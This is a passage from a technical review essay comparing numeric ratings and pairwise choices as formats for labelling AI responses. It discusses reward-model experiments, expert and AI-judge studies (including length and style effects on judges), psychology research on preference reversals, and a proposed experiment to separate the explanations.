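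| Win rate against DaVinci-003, judged by GPT-3.5 | Choice evaluation: rating model | Choice evaluation: choice model | Rating evaluation: rating model | Rating evaluation: choice model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, best-of-64 | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on selected responses | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| RoBERTa-Large, converted ratings | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 42.0% |

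In every row, the model trained in the same format as the evaluation does better. The margins after fine-tuning are 1.3 points and 1.0 point, small enough to be due to chance. The pattern also held for three of the groups of instructions within the 553, where the choice model led by 3.7 to 5.9 points when evaluated by choices and trailed by 0.2 to 6.2 points when evaluated by ratings. These results share instructions and training labels, so they are not fully independent, but their consistent direction makes chance a less likely explanation.

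In these repeats, GPT-3.5 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a reward model that learned any of GPT-3.5's judging habits would have an advantage. This makes the pattern easier to produce. Some of those habits may come from the wording of the two prompts, which differed in more than the form of the answer. The rating prompt asked GPT-3.5 to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The choice prompt included solved examples, one of which rejected a list of chores for tidying a room because it included shooting holes in the walls. The human evaluation avoids this circularity because the evaluators did not label the training data, but its result is less certain.

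### Training on converted ratings

The rating and choice models in the main experiment were trained with different loss functions as well as different labels. Regression, for instance, can use two responses that both got a 5, while the Bradley–Terry loss requires one of them to be the winner. Because of this difference, the models might have learned different things even if GPT-3.5's preferences had been exactly the same in both formats.

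The control with converted ratings tests this possibility. Bansal and colleagues turned each pair of unequal ratings into a winner and a loser, then trained RoBERTa-Large on these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss they used for the choices. The choice model still led by 2.3 points in the choice evaluation and trailed by 4.0 in the rating evaluation. The average shift towards the matching format was 3.2 points, compared with 4.6 when the rating model used regression. Given the margins of error, this difference may be due to chance.

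The control therefore makes it unlikely that the loss function is the whole explanation, and suggests that something in the labels contributes. Random labeling mistakes could explain why the two formats often disagree about a pair, and they could make either reward model worse, but they would not give a model a systematic advantage in an evaluation that uses its own format. So for GPT-3.5, the trained models are better evidence of a real difference between the formats than the reversal rate is.

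That difference might still come from the pairs each model learned from. Of the 42,000 pairs, 57.4 percent were tied and unusable after the ratings were converted, compared with 47.1 percent for the choices. This left about 17,900 pairs for the rating model and 22,200 for the choice model. The criteria for keeping a pair also differed. A rated pair was kept if GPT-3.5 gave the responses different scores, and a choice was kept if GPT-3.5 picked the same response in both orders.

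A stricter control would train both models only on the pairs that have a winner in both formats, a little under 10,000 in total. The two training sets would then differ only in the 38 percent of pairs where the winner changes between formats. If the shift towards the matching format remained, this would rule out the choice of pairs as the cause, but not the wording of the prompts.

Neither version of the control would identify which attributes mattered, because a win rate doesn't show why a response won. Someone would have to score the selected responses on each attribute to find out. If the abstract is right about people and GPT-3.5 behaves the same way, the choice model should have selected more accurate responses and the rating model denser ones. If the orange-peeling example is typical, the rating model's selections should also break fewer instructions, while the choice model's should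 be livelier.

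## Later comparisons with experts and AI judges

Bansal and colleagues took ratings from one group of people and choices from another, and measured few of the attributes that might have mattered. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 each avoid one of these problems, either by having the same experts use both formats or by changing a single attribute, such as length or tone, and looking at how the verdicts changed. Most report that one format was more consistent or more accurate, which could be true even if the attribute weights were the same in both.

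Lower noise raises all of a person's coefficients by the same factor, while a shift in weights changes the ratio between them. Either change could make her agree more with her colleagues, so a higher rate of agreement doesn't show which one occurred.

### Specialists who rated and compared the same paintings

Zhao and colleagues built PPAINT, a dataset in which 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged the same works in both formats. Each specialist worked on 50 paintings of one type (flower-and-bird, landscape or figure). They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception (roughly, the mood a painting conveys) and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same five dimensions, with a tie option. Because the same specialists used both formats, a difference between the formats can't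 come from a difference in taste between two groups, although paintings are very different from chatbot responses.

The specialists agreed more when they chose. Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, averaged 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. With five people, the average correlation between two people's rankings is

$$\bar r = \frac{5W - 1}{4}$$

or about 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for ratings.

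Some of this gap comes from the amount of work. A specialist gave each painting one rating per dimension but compared it with about 24 others, so errors in the comparisons were more likely to cancel out. The ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons 108. A five-point scale also forces many ties among 50 paintings, especially for the specialist who gave a 1 or a 5 in 81 percent of ratings. But the specialists also agreed more often on individual pairs when they compared the paintings directly. All five agreed on 42.4 percent of the 612 pairs, compared with 28.7 percent when Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to decide the same pairs. Everyone rated the paintings first, so familiarity with them may have helped the comparisons.

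The results by dimension give a hint about weights, but Zhao and colleagues calculated those results against a different reference ranking, so their size can't be compared with the gap between 0.795 and 0.697.

| Dimension | Average advantage of choices in Kendall's $W$ |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.275 |
| Artistic conception | 0.258 |
| Composition | 0.206 |
| Brush technique | 0.194 |
| Coloration | 0.181 |

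Lower noise is a simpler explanation for the advantage than changed weights. If changed weights were the main cause, the advantage should appear mostly in overall quality, where a specialist has to combine technique, colour and other attributes. But it is nearly as large for artistic conception and two thirds as large for coloration. Weights could still play some part in coloration, which is itself a mixture of finer attributes.

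Attribute weights might still have a small effect on judgments of overall quality. Zhao and colleagues argue that when experts give a single overall score, one may emphasise technique and another mood. If choosing led them all to rely on the same prominent criterion, they would agree more when choosing than when scoring. Researchers could check this with PPAINT's data by regressing each specialist's overall ratings, and separately her overall choices, on the paintings' scores for technique, coloration, composition and conception, then comparing the ratios of the coefficients. Those scores should come from other specialists, since her own would reflect her general impression of the painting. Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

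They trained two versions of a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on its own judgments of unlabelled paintings. One version learned from the model's ratings and the other from majority votes over its choices. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, a reward model tended to do better when the evaluation used the same format as its training data. Here, the version trained on choices did better even when the target was the specialists' average rating, with a rank correlation of 0.534 against 0.482. Less noisy labels could explain this result, and the choice labels were probably less noisy because they drew on 32 comparisons per painting instead of one score.

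### Lawyers with a rubric

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between formats. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. For each task, they told it to write outputs at three levels, excellent, good and intermediate, in six respects that included precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers judged the outputs. On one task, a lawyer used a rubric to score three outputs, one from each level. On the next, the lawyer compared three outputs in pairs. Each lawyer used both formats, but never on the same task.

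Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task and compared the resulting order of the three quality levels with the intended order. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. The gap between choices and scores was far smaller for individual judgments. A lawyer's choice favoured the output with the higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time, and her rubric scores did so 54.2 percent of the time, counting a tie as half.

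Pooling magnifies a modest difference like this one. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels. If each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{17-k}$$

which is about 93 percent for $p = 0.669$ and 64 percent for $p = 0.542$. The pooled judgments in fact put 91 percent of pairs of levels in the intended order for choices and 57 percent for rubrics. The contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 is therefore mostly what 17 slightly better judges would produce.

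If the outputs came out as intended, a shift in weights among the six attributes couldn't have caused the gap. An excellent output should be better than an intermediate one on all six, so it would score higher under any positive weights. The rubrics must have failed to preserve the intended order because of noise, criteria too coarse to register the differences, or attributes outside the six.

A rubric also differs from an overall rating in a way that matters for the hypothesis. The total score is

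$$S = p_1 c_1 + p_2 c_2 + \dots + p_K c_K$$

where $c_k$ is how far the output meets criterion $k$ and $p_k$ is the number of points that criterion carries. The lawyer judges only the $c_k$. The experts who wrote the rubric had already fixed every $p_k$, and with them the attribute weights, so scale compatibility has little to act on. A lawyer giving an overall score from 1 to 7 would have to decide for herself how much a missed deadline counts against a persuasive argument.

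The rubrics and the lawyers' choices may well have weighted attributes differently here, but that difference would come from the people who wrote the rubrics. In five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined, 67 of 84 items matched one of the six respects, mostly completeness. Lawyers who were free to choose could also reward good judgment or a nuanced argument. Single criteria also often failed to distinguish outputs from different levels, with about three quarters of such comparisons ending in ties.

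A rubric's fixed points can change which outputs an AI judge scores higher. GPT-5.4 awarded excellent outputs more points than intermediate ones (10.3 to 9.4 on average), but it also deducted more from them for errors and irrelevant material (3.0 to 1.9), so they scored slightly lower overall (7.3 to 7.5). Removing the deductions, which gives those criteria a weight of zero, raised the share of tasks on which excellent outputs beat intermediate ones from 37 to 83 percent. The same change made little difference when lawyers did the scoring.

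### Switching which output is longer

In 99.3 percent of the original comparisons, the output with the higher intended quality was also longer, so a lawyer who seemed to recognise quality might just have been favouring length. To test this, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with a longer version of the weaker output. For example, if the excellent output had 1,200 words and the weaker one 600, Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one with about 1,800. The excellent output was unchanged, but it was now about 600 words shorter than the weaker one instead of 600 words longer.

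| Weaker output | Pairs | Excellent output preferred, original lengths | Excellent output preferred, lengths switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues split the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't, and assume that the switch reverses only $L$:

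$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This makes $L$ 13.3 points and $Q$ 7.0, so about two thirds of the preference for excellent outputs was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval of 43 to 94 percent. It also doesn't prove a bias, because a longer memo may contain more useful analysis.

Length, or something that accompanied it, clearly had a large influence on the lawyers' choices. Bansal and colleagues found no such pattern, but their responses averaged about 50 words, while these outputs often differed in length by several hundred words. The test can't show whether length counts for more in choices than in scores, because nobody scored the new outputs with a rubric. If length affected rubric scores just as strongly relative to quality, the weights would be the same in both formats.

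The size of the length difference mattered little. In the original comparisons, lawyers preferred the output with the higher intended quality 64.0 percent of the time when the lengths differed by at most 337 words, and 65.7 percent of the time when they differed by 962 words or more. This percentage would rise steadily with the difference if lawyers judged by a weighted sum of attributes. A lawyer who leaned towards the longer output, however much longer it was, would produce the flat pattern, but could follow that rule only when seeing both outputs. The rule resembles the shortcut that Tversky and colleagues proposed for choices, although their shortcut relies on the most important attribute and length is probably just the most conspicuous one here. The resemblance is speculative because other differences between the outputs could have hidden a rise.

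Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI judges, including some released in 2026. All eight recovered the intended quality order better when choosing between outputs than when applying a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the output with the higher intended quality in 89.0 percent of its choices but only 46.5 percent of its rubric verdicts. The figures were 82.0 and 53.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 59.9 and 42.7 percent for GPT-5.4. Always picking the longer output would have given 99 percent accuracy, so high accuracy in these choices may partly reflect a preference for longer outputs. The test with switched lengths included only lawyers, not AI judges.

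Another experiment is better suited to estimating attribute weights. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs of outputs with mixed profiles, such as excellent precision with intermediate depth. It favoured the output with the higher average level in 58 percent of choices and 45 percent of rubric verdicts, a gap much like the one between neighbouring levels in the main design. The researchers set each profile in advance, so a regression on the six respects could show which ones gained or lost influence between formats, but the researchers report only the overall percentages.

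### When style competes with the stated criterion

Changes in style can also easily sway the choices of AI judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot responses a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without correcting any mistakes. For example, one response to a puzzle about bus passengers gave the answer as 15 instead of 38, and the assertive version called it "indisputable" that 15 people had boarded. The judges were two Llama and two Qwen models, now several generations old.

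After the rewrite, the judges' choices flipped much more often than their scores, and the three styles had nearly identical effects. Assertiveness flipped 35.5 percent of choices and 9.0 percent of scores, wordiness 35.2 and 9.3 percent, and flattery 34.9 and 9.7 percent.

This looks like the opposite of the prominence effect. In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the judges to consider only whether a response followed its formatting instructions. The judges' choices again leaned towards the more stylish response. Under the prominence effect, instruction-following should have dominated choices even more than it dominated scores, because it was now both the most important attribute and the easiest to defend.

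But in the first of those experiments, both responses followed every instruction. If $d$ is the difference in instruction-following and $t$ the difference in tone, the judge is comparing

$$w_{\text{inst}}\, d + w_{\text{tone}}\, t$$

with zero. When $d$ is zero, the tone decides the choice however small its weight is. A judge that cares a hundred times more about instructions will still pick the assertive response, unless it calls a tie. The judges did so in only 2 to 7 percent of choices, whereas 85 to 93 percent of their scores tied. Suppose a confident tone is worth a fifth of a point. Two responses worth 6.0 and 6.2 both get a 6, while a judge that has to pick one picks the second. The weights are the same in both formats, so this experiment neither supports nor contradicts prominence.

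Rounding might also explain much of the gap between 35 and 9 percent. Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score as an average of the seven possible numbers, weighted by the judge's probabilities, but such frequent ties suggest that they then rounded it. Suppose the new style adds 0.4 points in both formats. A choice flips whenever the original lead was smaller than 0.4, but the rounded scores flip only if a rounding boundary also falls between the two new totals. If the leads in these pairs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the new totals differ by 0.2 on average. Since the boundaries are one point apart, only about 20 percent of the flips in choices would appear in the scores. If 35 percent of choices flip, then about 7 percent of scores do. The 0.4 is invented, and a bigger boost would flip a larger share of scores, but one set of weights could produce a gap of this size.

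A fairer test sets style against a real difference in the stated criterion. Tripathi and colleagues did this by pairing a response that followed all three of a prompt's instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. One prompt asked for an advertisement for a portable camera that had up to four words in capitals, was entirely in double quotes and included the word "innovative". Simple text checks can verify such rules, so each pair had a correct answer.

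With no added style, scores and pairwise choices both usually identified the better response, especially when the other one broke more instructions. The researchers then made the response that broke instructions more assertive. When it broke one or two instructions, choices became much less accurate, while scores stayed almost as accurate as before. Rounding doesn't explain this as easily, because the scores did differ between the responses.

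Lower noise in the scores could partly explain why tone affects them less than it affects choices. Suppose that, in choices, a broken instruction is worth 2 units of noise and an assertive tone 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, giving the assertive tone to the response that breaks the instruction lowers accuracy from 88 to 62 percent. If scores have the same weights and a third of the noise, accuracy still falls noticeably, from almost 100 to 82 percent. It would stay steady only if the scores were even less noisy than that. The more natural reading is that these judges give tone more weight, relative to instructions, when they choose than when they score.

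That direction is consistent with scale compatibility, if countable instructions do suit a numeric scale, but not with prominence. Bansal and colleagues' example about peeling oranges is in the same direction. But the difficulty of the task could also explain the result. To choose, a judge had to check three instructions in each of two responses and give its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. If the checking was too difficult, the judge may have relied on tone instead. We wouldn't expect prominence to favour an attribute that the judge had failed to assess.

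The rewriting also changed more than tone. The plain advertisement introduces a camera that combines convenience with quality, while the assertive one urges readers to unleash their creativity. Punchy writing is a merit in an advertisement, even if the judge was told to ignore it. The test covers only one style and two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Even so, the test is the best evidence among these later studies that attributes can carry different weights in the two formats.

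### Conflicts that are mostly ties

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges' scores conflicted with their choices across 10,800 pairs of responses. With scores from 1 to 5, the conflict rate ranged from 23 to 37 percent. The paper introduces the problem as lower-scored responses winning comparisons, but the rate also includes every pair that tied in one format and not in the other, the type that made up most of the disagreement in Bansal and colleagues' data. The share of pairs in which a lower-scored response won must therefore be smaller, and the published rates don't separate it from the ties.

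To see how much of the conflict came from coarse scores, the researchers asked the judge for scores on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it.

| Judge | Conflicts, 1–5 scores | Conflicts, finer scores | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 36% |
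| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 19% |

Finer scores therefore removed between a fifth and about a third of the conflicts. This probably understates the effect of coarseness, because finer scores also create new conflicts when the pairwise choice is a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and recorded a tie if its pick changed. When the coarse scores were also equal, the formats agreed. Finer scores usually put one response slightly ahead, so the same tied choice now counts as a conflict. Some of the remaining 15 to 29 percent must be pairs like this, in which neither format contradicts the other.

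Noise also accounts for some of the conflicts. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 AI judges each score the same responses ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70 to 80 percent of the time, and the least consistent about 40 to 50 percent. A judge this inconsistent would produce conflicts with any other set of verdicts.

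Girrbach and colleagues also separate ties from reversals, but they compare the judges' scores with preferences from a different model, GPT-4. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1 percent of pairs, tied in 42.5 percent and scored it lower in 7.4 percent. On a ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1 percent, with most of the drop going to pairs where the preferred response scored higher (61.2 percent) rather than lower (11.7 percent). Across all 12 judges, between 6 and 25 percent of pairs were reversals on the five-point scale. Because the scores and preferences come from different models, the reversals reflect differences in the models' preferences as well as any effect of format.

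Choices are also inconsistent, mainly when two texts are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six AI judges compare school reading passages that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4 mini kept its choice when the order of the passages changed in 96 percent of the pairs that the teachers ranked furthest apart, but in only 66 percent of the closest pairs. They point out that the Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern.

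Noise makes the verdict unpredictable in any close pair, even when the responses are nearly the same on every attribute. A change of weights between ratings and choices could make ratings reliably favour one response and choices the other only when the responses differ greatly on some attributes and their advantages cancel out. None of these studies reports conflicts for such pairs separately.

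## Other explanations, and the experiment that would separate them

Ratings and pairwise choices could rank two responses differently even without scale compatibility or the prominence effect. An annotator usually sees one response at a time when rating, but sees two together when choosing. Seeing the second response may change what she notices in the first, whether she is asked for a rating or a choice.

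### Seeing one response or two

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call these situations separate and joint evaluation. An early experiment in their review shows how easily the difference between them can be confused with a difference in response mode. People imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour, either with $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour or with $500 each. When they saw both settlements and said which was more acceptable, 75 percent picked the first. When they saw one at a time and rated it, 71 percent rated the second higher. Annotators who switch from choosing to rating likewise change both the kind of answer they give and the number of options they see.

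In a later experiment that kept the form of the answer fixed, Hsee asked 202 students how much they would pay for one or both of two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003 percent, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01 percent. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that distortion in most changers on the market ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 percent.

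| What students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both changers, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One changer, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both changers, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One changer, with range | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range of distortion figures, those who saw both CD changers would pay more for the one with better sound, while those who saw only one would pay more if it was the one that held more discs. Everyone answered in dollars, so the response mode can't explain the reversal. Hsee and colleagues argue that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 0.01 percent distortion is good or bad, so the figure has little effect on what they would pay until they see it next to 0.003 percent. Telling students the range made distortion easier to judge without a comparison, and the reversal disappeared.

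The same lack of context can make numeric ratings less sensitive to an attribute. In another experiment, 294 students each saw a fictional applicant's score on a single test and rated the applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Students who knew nothing about the test rated an applicant with 1,400 points only 0.7 higher than one with 1,100. Among students who knew that these were the best and worst possible scores, the difference was 5.3, more than seven times as large.

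In the maple leaf example, this account predicts the same reversal as prominence does. An annotator who knows little about pigments can't easily fault the lively response when she reads it alone. If she reads it next to the dull one, she may notice that the two differ on when the red pigment appears, and look it up. She can judge liveliness without the comparison, so accuracy would gain weight when she sees both responses, even if she doesn't consider it the most important attribute and nobody asks her to choose.

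Instructions may work the other way. Hsee and colleagues point out that people can often judge an attribute alone if it has only two values, such as whether a vase is broken. A poem either keeps to eight lines or doesn't, so the line limit should have its full influence in a single rating, while attributes that are harder to judge gain influence when two poems are compared. This may also explain the orange-peeling example, and why an assertive tone swayed AI judges more easily in their choices than in their scores.

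If this account is right, ratings should come close to choices when annotators rate two responses side by side. Showing annotators very good and very bad responses before they start should also narrow the gap, because they would then know the range. Prominence predicts that side-by-side ratings will still differ from choices. In the 1990 experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, side-by-side ratings fell between separate ratings and choices, so both accounts may be partly right.

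Annotators who rate responses one at a time still remember earlier responses, so their evaluations are not fully separate. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum for this reason. If evaluability is the cause, the gap between formats should be largest at the start of an annotation job and shrink as annotators learn the range of responses.

In a small extra study, Bansal and colleagues showed annotators two AI responses side by side and had them rate each from 1 to 7. The verdicts from these ratings differed from the verdicts from single ratings in 58 percent of 500 pairs. Single ratings and choices had differed in 59 percent, so showing a second response seems to have changed the verdicts about as much as the whole switch from single ratings to choices.

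Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators focus on different qualities when they see two responses. They may be right, but noise could also explain most of the 58 percent. If side-by-side ratings tied as often as single ones, two unrelated sets of verdicts would have differed in about 66 percent of pairs. The natural baseline is how often a second round of single ratings would have disagreed with the first, which the study does not report. It also does not compare side-by-side ratings with choices. Close agreement between those two would have suggested that the number of responses shown was the main cause.

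### Noise in difficult comparisons

A reversal caused by noise need not be random. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that people have stable preferences but find it hard to compare options that involve large trade-offs. In their model, the ease of comparing options $x$ and $y$ is

$$\tau_{xy} = H\left(\frac{|U(x)-U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k (x_k-y_k)|}\right)$$

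where $U$ is the weighted sum of the attributes, $\beta_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$, and $H$ is an increasing function. The top of the fraction is the overall difference in value. The bottom adds up the differences on each attribute without letting them cancel.

With a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on liveliness, the accurate maple leaf response totalled 21 and the lively one 20. The fraction is 1/11, or 0.09, because the lively response's weighted lead of 5 on liveliness almost cancels the accurate response's weighted lead of 6 on accuracy. If we replace the lively response with one that is as dull as the accurate one but slightly less accurate, scoring 8.5 on accuracy and 3 on liveliness, the total is still 20 but the fraction is 1, the maximum. The accurate response still leads by one point, but that lead is now obvious, whereas it was hard to see against the lively response.

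Shubatt and Yang tested this with choices between phone plans that had up to four kinds of fee. One plan in each pair was cheaper. When people faced the same choice again, they changed their answer about 5 percent of the time if the fraction was near its maximum, and more than four times as often if it was lowest. Noise is therefore greatest in pairs where the attributes conflict. A change in weights would also reverse choices mostly in those pairs, so reversals there aren't enough to show that the weights changed.

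In the model, someone choosing between two options still picks the better one more than half the time. But someone valuing a single option who can't tell where it belongs on a list of prices tends to put it near the middle. Shubatt and Yang apply this to a gamble with a 19 percent chance of $23.50 and another with a 94 percent chance of $4.75. The risky gamble is hard to compare with a sum of money, so its price moves up towards the middle of the range from $0 to $23.50. The safe one is almost a sum of money already, so its price stays close to its real value. A person who prefers the safe gamble can therefore put a higher price on the risky one without changing her preferences.

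In an experiment with 151 people, choices favoured safe gambles while average prices favoured risky ones. The reversal disappeared when people stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. Scale compatibility predicts this as well, because people should give probability more weight when they answer in probabilities. Reports of uncertainty support the difficulty account more specifically. People felt 56 percent more uncertain about risky gambles than safe ones when answering in dollars, but 16 percent less uncertain when answering in probabilities. Among those who answered in dollars, the reversal rate was 15.6 percentage points higher in the more uncertain half, though this difference was only borderline significant.

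Shubatt and Yang used price lists, but the idea extends to ratings from 1 to 7. Suppose a steady response is worth 6 and a mixed one, brilliant in places and confused in others, is worth 6.4. The mixed response is harder to place, so its rating is only 60 percent as far from the middle of the scale as its true value, compared with 90 percent for the steady one. The steady response then gets the higher rating, 5.8 against 5.4, although a careful chooser would prefer the mixed one. Among poor responses, the mixed one is rated too high instead. If the steady response is worth 2 and the mixed one 1.6, the steady one is rated 2.2 and the mixed one 2.6.

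If the difficulty account is right, ratings should penalise mixed responses when both responses are good and favour them when both are poor. If accuracy instead has less weight in ratings than in choices, accurate responses should fare worse in ratings than in choices in both cases.

### Combining attributes in a different way

People might also judge each attribute the same way but combine the attributes differently. Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, argue that people add the values of a gamble's probability and prize when they rate it but multiply them when they price it, which can reverse the order of two gambles even if the weights stay the same.

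In their data, the order of the answers alone can distinguish such a switch from a change in weights. About 40 students in each condition rated 36 gambles from 0 to 80 or stated the most they would pay to play them. Four of the gambles are enough to illustrate the argument.

| Gamble | Average price | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 29% chance of $3.00 | $0.85 | 23.0 |
| 9% chance of $9.70 | $0.88 | 20.4 |
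| 29% chance of $17.50 | $3.98 | 38.0 |
| 9% chance of $56.70 | $3.90 | 43.0 |

A greater weight on the prize in prices than in ratings can't explain the results for both pairs of gambles. It should make prices favor the gamble with the bigger prize more than ratings do in both pairs. This happened in the pair with small prizes, where the 9 percent chance of $9.70 had the higher price and the lower rating. But in the pair with large prizes, the 9 percent chance of $56.70 had the lower price and the higher rating.

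A change from multiplying to adding can explain the pattern. The bigger prize in each pair is a little over three times the smaller one, so when people multiply, the difference in prizes matters about equally in both pairs. When they add, the extra $39.20 in the second pair matters much more than the extra $6.70 in the first. The price differences are only 3 and 8 cents, so these four gambles would be weak evidence on their own, but Mellers and colleagues found similar patterns in a second set of conditions with a different mix of gambles.

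Neither of their tasks was a choice, and applying the idea to AI responses takes some guesswork. Perhaps annotators who choose between responses ignore liveliness when a response has a serious factual error, whereas annotators who rate responses give some credit for accuracy and some for liveliness. Liveliness would then help accurate responses more than inaccurate ones in choices, but help both equally in ratings. If the formats differed only in attribute weights, liveliness would help accurate and inaccurate responses equally within each format.

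The rule may also depend on what else is in the batch. When Mellers and colleagues added gambles with zero or negative outcomes, the order of the ratings changed in a way that suggested more people were multiplying. Including some useless or dangerous responses in a batch might similarly change how annotators rate the rest.

### Ceilings, ties and different people

Some apparent changes in weight come from how researchers record and analyse labels. The ceiling of a rating scale can produce one. Suppose an inaccurate, dull response deserves a 5, accuracy adds 2 points and liveliness adds 1. The four possible responses deserve 5, 6, 7 and 8, but on a seven-point scale the best one can only get a 7. Accuracy now adds an average of 1.5 points and liveliness 0.5, so the ratio of their regression coefficients rises from 2 to 3 although the annotator's weights haven't changed.

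A ceiling effect is realistic, since about 80 percent of the responses in Bansal and colleagues' data scored above 4 and people gave many of them a 7. But a ceiling only turns differences into ties and can't make the worse response score higher. If a ceiling is the cause, the change in the ratio should disappear with weaker responses or a scale with more room at the top.

When labelers must pick a winner, a tiny difference in tone can decide a pair that would tie in ratings. Allowing ties in both formats or in neither would reduce this difference between the formats. If ties alone cause the gap in attribute weights, the gap should also vanish among pairs where both formats pick a winner.

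Different groups of annotators can produce a gap for an even simpler reason. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight of length in people's ratings averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. (The unit is the change in a standardised rating for one standard deviation of extra length.) With 13 people in each group, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues, the difference between the two group averages would have a standard deviation of

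$$0.17 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{13}+\tfrac{1}{13}} \approx 0.07$$

or nearly 30 percent of the average weight, even if both groups did exactly the same task. This explanation predicts no consistent gap when the same people rate and choose.

### An experiment with four tasks

No published experiment appears to separate all these explanations for AI responses, but a simple design could. Writers first produce nine answers of the same length to each of a few dozen factual prompts, combining three levels of accuracy with three levels of liveliness so that the two attributes vary independently. A separate group checks that the lively versions contain the same facts as the dull ones, since rewriting for tone can change the content. Another group judges which attribute matters more, so that the researchers don't decide which is prominent after seeing the results.

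The same annotators then do four tasks. They rate one response alone, rate two responses side by side, choose between two responses, and decide whether to accept or reject one response. The tasks cover every combination of rating or choosing with one or two responses in view. Ordinary labels come only from the first and third tasks, which differ in both respects.

Suppose accuracy has the same weight as liveliness in single ratings and twice the weight in pairwise choices. The ratios in the other two tasks would then show where the change comes from:

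| Cause of the change | Rate one | Rate two | Accept or reject one | Choose between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response mode | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number of responses in view | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both, in equal parts | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |

If only the amount of noise differs, and it doesn't pull ratings towards the middle, the ratio should be the same in all four tasks.

Accepting or rejecting is the least familiar task. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a home buyer who turns down every house on the market and then has to decide on new ones as they come up. For AI responses, the annotator could decide whether to send a response to the user or discard it, knowing that the user would then get another response chosen at random from the same system. She never sees the replacement, so she can't compare the two in detail. The probability that she accepts response $y$ is

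$$P(\text{accept } y) = \sigma\big(J(y) - t\big)$$

where $J(y)$ is her judgment of the response and $t$ is the lowest standard she will accept. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the second response replaced by a fixed threshold. The threshold affects how many responses she accepts but not the ratio of the attribute weights.

If an annotator accepts nearly every response, her decisions contain little information, so the pool should include enough poor responses that she accepts about half. People asked what to accept can also weigh the same options differently from people asked what to reject, so half the annotators should decide which responses to send and half which to discard. Accepting and rejecting could also be seen as a two-point rating scale. Asking some annotators to label responses "good" or "bad", without the labels determining which responses are sent, would show whether making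 the decision changes their judgments.

Prominence might not appear when annotators accept or reject a single response, because the shortcut of taking whichever option is better on the most important attribute requires two options. An annotator could adapt the shortcut by rejecting any response with a factual error, but she may not. If accuracy gains weight only when people choose between two responses, and not when they rate responses side by side or accept or reject them, that would suggest a form of prominence that depends on comparison.

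Using the same people for every task removes differences in taste, but they can remember earlier responses. A person who rates the lively answer about maple leaves a minute after the dull one is no longer judging it alone. Each session should therefore include only one task and at most one response or pair per prompt, and sessions should be at least several days apart. The order of the tasks should vary between people, so that the first session also provides a comparison of the formats that earlier tasks can't affect.

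### Telling a change in weights from a change in noise

A single regression can cover all four tasks. Let $C$ be 1 for choices and accept-or-reject decisions and 0 for ratings, and let $T$ be 1 when two responses are in view and 0 when there is only one. The judgment behind each answer is

$$J(y) = \sum_k \left(\beta_k + \gamma_k C + \delta_k T + \eta_k C T\right) z_k(y) + \varepsilon$$

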